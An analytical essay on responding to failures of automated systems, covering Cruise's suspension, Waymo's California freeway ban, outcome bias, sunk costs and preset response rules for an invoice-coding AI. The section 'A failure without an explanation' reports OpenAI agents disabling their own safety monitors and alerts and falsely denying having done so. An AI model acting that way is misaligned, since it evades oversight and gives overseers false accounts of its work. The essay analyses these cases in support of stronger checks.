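Three real decisions show how hard this reasoning is to apply with incomplete information. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the suspension order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023). On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's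 permits for driverless cars.

By then the DMV knew about the crash and had learned from another agency that Cruise's account was incomplete. The DMV says the video its officials saw on 3 October ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video in its briefings, but that connection problems probably disrupted playback in three of them. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. In findings Cruise published, the firm blamed poor leadership and said the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive.

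The crash alone was a fairly weak reason to keep the cars off the road once Cruise had fixed the software. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or one to ten times per 100 million miles. RAND's figures for human drivers imply more than 70 reported injuries over the same distance, so this defect by itself would not have made Cruise's cars more dangerous than human drivers. But the estimate covers only one defect, and Cruise did not finish it until two days after the suspension.

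The missing information was a stronger reason. A safety record that leaves out failures makes cars look safer than they are. Officials who learn that a company left out the worst part of one crash have to wonder whether the rest of its record is complete, so a single omission can weaken evidence from millions of miles of driving.

The DMV also assumed that the problem might go beyond this rare sequence of events. It wrote that the cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, and applied this to Cruise's test vehicles as well. That was a reasonable precaution, since all 950 copies of the software turned out to have the defect. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, which is roughly what full checking means for a car. Cruise then chose to stop its supervised driving too.

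### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo had a much better record when California restricted it, and the restriction was narrower. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account to the federal road safety regulator, describes what happened the following spring:

- In April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.
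- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and address the root causes.
- On 16 June, Waymo began installing new software on all 3,871 affected cars, and nine days later it began returning to freeways.

On 5 November three cars entered another construction zone, on Route 101. The next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo continued its city service but stopped freeway rides in other states too, which made sense because the cars there run the same software.

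*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 "largely isolated incidents" and said they had caused no collisions or injuries. The lack of injuries is not very reassuring when cars drive at speed into places where people work on foot. It is also hard to believe the incidents were isolated when a third group of incursions followed two attempts to prevent them. Suppose the DMV had been 90% confident in June that the new software worked. If working software had a 5% chance of another such incident by November, and software that didn't work had a 90% chance, the probability that the correction had failed would rise from 10% to 67%. The three cars count as one piece of evidence because they made the same mistake at the same closure.

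A ban on freeways alone assumes that the danger is mostly confined to them. Their higher speeds are a good reason to think so. International Business Times UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025) quotes Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford, who pointed out at the launch that errors can have worse consequences on freeways. Waymo's long mileage record did not settle the matter, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. But the underlying weakness may also affect driving on other roads. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a second recall in November, which followed a collision and concerned how the cars respond to officers directing traffic at intersections.

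The DMV was justified in imposing a broader restriction because narrow remedies had failed twice, even though no one had published a comparison of how often human drivers enter closed lanes. In April, Waymo had tried measures such as keeping its cars away from known closures, but seven cars drove into a construction zone a month later. The June update had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when the cars detected a possible construction zone, but the patrol cars in November were holding traffic back while crews cleared debris.

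Before its robotaxis can return to California freeways, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. By the rule of three, the cars would have to handle about 300 different closures without a mistake to show that they enter fewer than 1% of the closures they meet. Seven cars passing the same closure would provide little more evidence than one car. Waymo can gather this evidence safely because it still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

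### A failure without an explanation

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. One agent was told not to send messages on a workplace chat app, and took this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. Another removed its monitoring while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

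The company was considering whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or the models had a tendency to evade monitoring, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The false denial fits evasion better, while the instruction about messages fits overeagerness better. Nobody knows how often a merely overeager agent would also give a false account of what it had done, so nobody can use Bayes' rule to get a useful probability from these facts.

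OpenAI responded by making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for a tendency to evade it, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that the models involved were already public. OpenAI's response corresponds to carrying on and improving the checks in the invoice example.

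Improving the checks makes sense under both explanations, because an agent that cannot reach its monitor cannot switch it off, whatever its reasons. Carrying on is harder to justify, because this kind of failure undermines the checks that usually make it safe. If a faulty invoice AI could hide half of its errors from the clerks, they would catch 35% instead of 70%. Full checking would then cost $310,000 a month, which is more than pausing the AI would cost.

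The missing explanation also makes a targeted restriction difficult. Waymo's incidents all involved closures or police controlling traffic, so the DMV could restrict its cars on the roads where such incidents were most dangerous. OpenAI could not say which tasks would lead an agent to disable its monitoring again. Until it can, it would be safer to restrict agents according to the damage they could do unobserved. An agent that can change security settings would then need a person's approval for each change, while one that only drafts text could continue as before. This would be stricter than waiting for the research to finish but much milder than withdrawing the models, which the evidence in these two cases, from coding work inside the company, would not by itself support.

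### Pressures on the people who decide

Leaders who have worked out the best response may still choose another, because others will judge them by the outcome. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate medical decisions, such as whether to operate on a heart patient. The students rated the same decision, made with the same information, lower if the patient died. Dillon and Tinsley also found this effect, called outcome bias, in their experiment on near misses.

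Suppose 50 managers each put the probability of a fault at 2% and carry on. All of them have chosen correctly, but on average one has a faulty system and loses $400,000 that month. If the firm punishes that manager, the others will learn to check everything even when the probability of a fault is 2%, which costs about $31,000 a month more than carrying on.

People also assign blame for the errors they can see. If a manager replaces a sound AI with unchecked clerks, the extra errors look like ordinary office mistakes and nobody traces them to the decision, whereas a manager who keeps the AI must answer for every error it makes. At Cruise, the chief executive and two other senior executives left after the crash, and nine more people, including key leaders, left in December 2023. Most of the criticism concerned how they handled the evidence, so the departures do not show that leaders lose their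 jobs over a technical failure alone.

Publicity shows people a vivid incident but usually not how much the system was used. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per mile fell. Video of the car trying to pass the highway patrol had more than 3.3 million views, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The ban followed within a week, though the DMV's main stated reason was the construction zones, and nobody outside the agency can tell how much the video influenced the decision.

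Publicity can distort leaders' statements as well as their decisions. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting early reports that their car, rather than the human driver, had caused the accident. They kept sharing an incomplete account after they knew the car had dragged the pedestrian.

Legal liability is partly a real cost that should count when choosing a response. Fortune (2024) reported that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating GM and Cruise, and that allegations of a cover-up could lead to a $1.5 million fine. Much of that legal risk came from what people did after the crash. A firm that fears liability may be tempted to write less down, but an incomplete record can cost it more than the original error.

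Money already spent has the opposite effect and encourages decision-makers to keep a bad system. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students put more money into a failing division if they had chosen to invest in it themselves. According to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016 when it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. For more than a year before that, its executives had repeatedly said they were committed to Cruise (Mathews, 2024). Sunk costs may have contributed, but the hope of a large future business could explain the same behaviour. GM's stated reasons for leaving were further expense and growing competition, which were appropriate because they concerned the future.

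### What a firm stops learning when it drops a system

Withdrawing a system also stops the evidence that could show the withdrawal was a mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never again sit on a hot stove, or on a cold one. People who overrate something find out because they keep using it, but people who underrate it avoid it and so don't discover their mistake. Denrell and March argue that this kind of learning can produce behaviour that looks like an aversion to risk or change.

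Suppose 1,000 firms each buy the invoice system, and 50 of the systems are faulty. Every firm checks 100 invoices against the ground truth and withdraws its system if it finds an error.

| | Sound systems | Faulty systems |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn after an error | 90 | 43 |
| Kept | 860 | 7 |

About two-thirds of the firms that withdraw their system give up a good one and will never find out. The seven firms that keep a faulty system will probably discover the fault soon if they continue to audit.

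Using a system less, instead of dropping it, weakens the effect but does not remove it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who merely choose an option less often when they think it is worse. They still collect less evidence about it, so they correct an unfairly low opinion more slowly.

An accounts department can easily avoid most of this problem. While the clerks code invoices by hand, the AI can code 300 of the same invoices each month without anyone acting on its answers. Someone else can then settle any disagreements between the clerks and the AI. Self-driving cars are harder to test this way, because while a human drives, the computer's choices don't affect what happens next.

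### Rules fixed in advance

Managers can resist many of these pressures by setting a rule for responding to failures before one occurs. They then choose without knowing the outcome or whom it will embarrass, and their superiors can later judge them on whether they followed the rule. A useful rule also includes the evidence needed to return to normal use. Factory inspection plans work this way, but they vary only the amount of checking. The invoice firm could set similar rules for its other responses.

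| Trigger | Response | Evidence that restores normal use |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of a fault rises above 13.5%, for example after two errors in an audit of 300 | Check every invoice | The probability falls below 5%, which takes about 150 clean checks after two such errors |
| Several similar errors on one kind of invoice | Clerks code that kind by hand | A known cause, and 100 correct results on test invoices of that kind |
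| An error that could have caused an irreversible loss, or a fault that hides errors from the checks | Pause the AI | A known cause, a correction, and a month of parallel coding with no serious error |
| The same defect returns after two corrections | Withdraw the AI, except for parallel coding | A new version that passes the tests the firm would give a new product |

The first rule uses a lower threshold for relaxing than for tightening, so that the firm doesn't switch back and forth whenever the probability hovers around 13.5%. The second and third require test results as well as a known cause. Waymo's condition for returning to freeways in June was that it had identified and addressed the root causes, and five months later its cars were in construction zones again. Most of the school bus violations that federal investigators are now examining also came after Waymo said it had deployed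 a remedy.

California's regulations set out in advance the grounds on which the DMV may suspend a permit, including unsafe performance and misrepresenting safety information. A suspension has no time limit and ends when the company satisfies the DMV. This keeps a suspension from expiring before the problem is fixed, but the company cannot know how much evidence will be enough. In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that also allow targeted restrictions, so it can match its response to the problem more closely. It used that power against Waymo seven months later.

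Rules work less well for failures their writers didn't anticipate. Cruise's cars had a preset response to each type of collision, often to pull over out of traffic, which is sensible after most collisions. When one car hit a pedestrian, the software classified the collision as a side impact and followed the rule for side impacts.

OpenAI had a similar problem with an organisational rule. In May and June 2026 its agents were writing to an outside wiki, whose moderators began deleting the material. OpenAI handled this as a research matter rather than a security incident. The company said, SiliconANGLE reports, that it had historically treated misalignment (AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intend) "largely as a research question" to report in publications. It said it had changed its approach because such behaviour was starting to have new kinds of real-world effects. In September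 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose such cases. A disclosure rule ensures that people hear about a strange failure, but somebody still has to decide whether to keep the system running.

A default response for failures that fit no category would be more useful than additional rules, since the next unfamiliar failure may not fit those either. The invoice firm could pause the AI on the affected kind of work and give a named manager, preferably not the one who bought the system, one working day to choose a response and write down the reasons. Even if the pause covered every invoice, coding them by hand for a day would cost only about $8,000 more than leaving the AI running, assuming a 2% probability of a fault.
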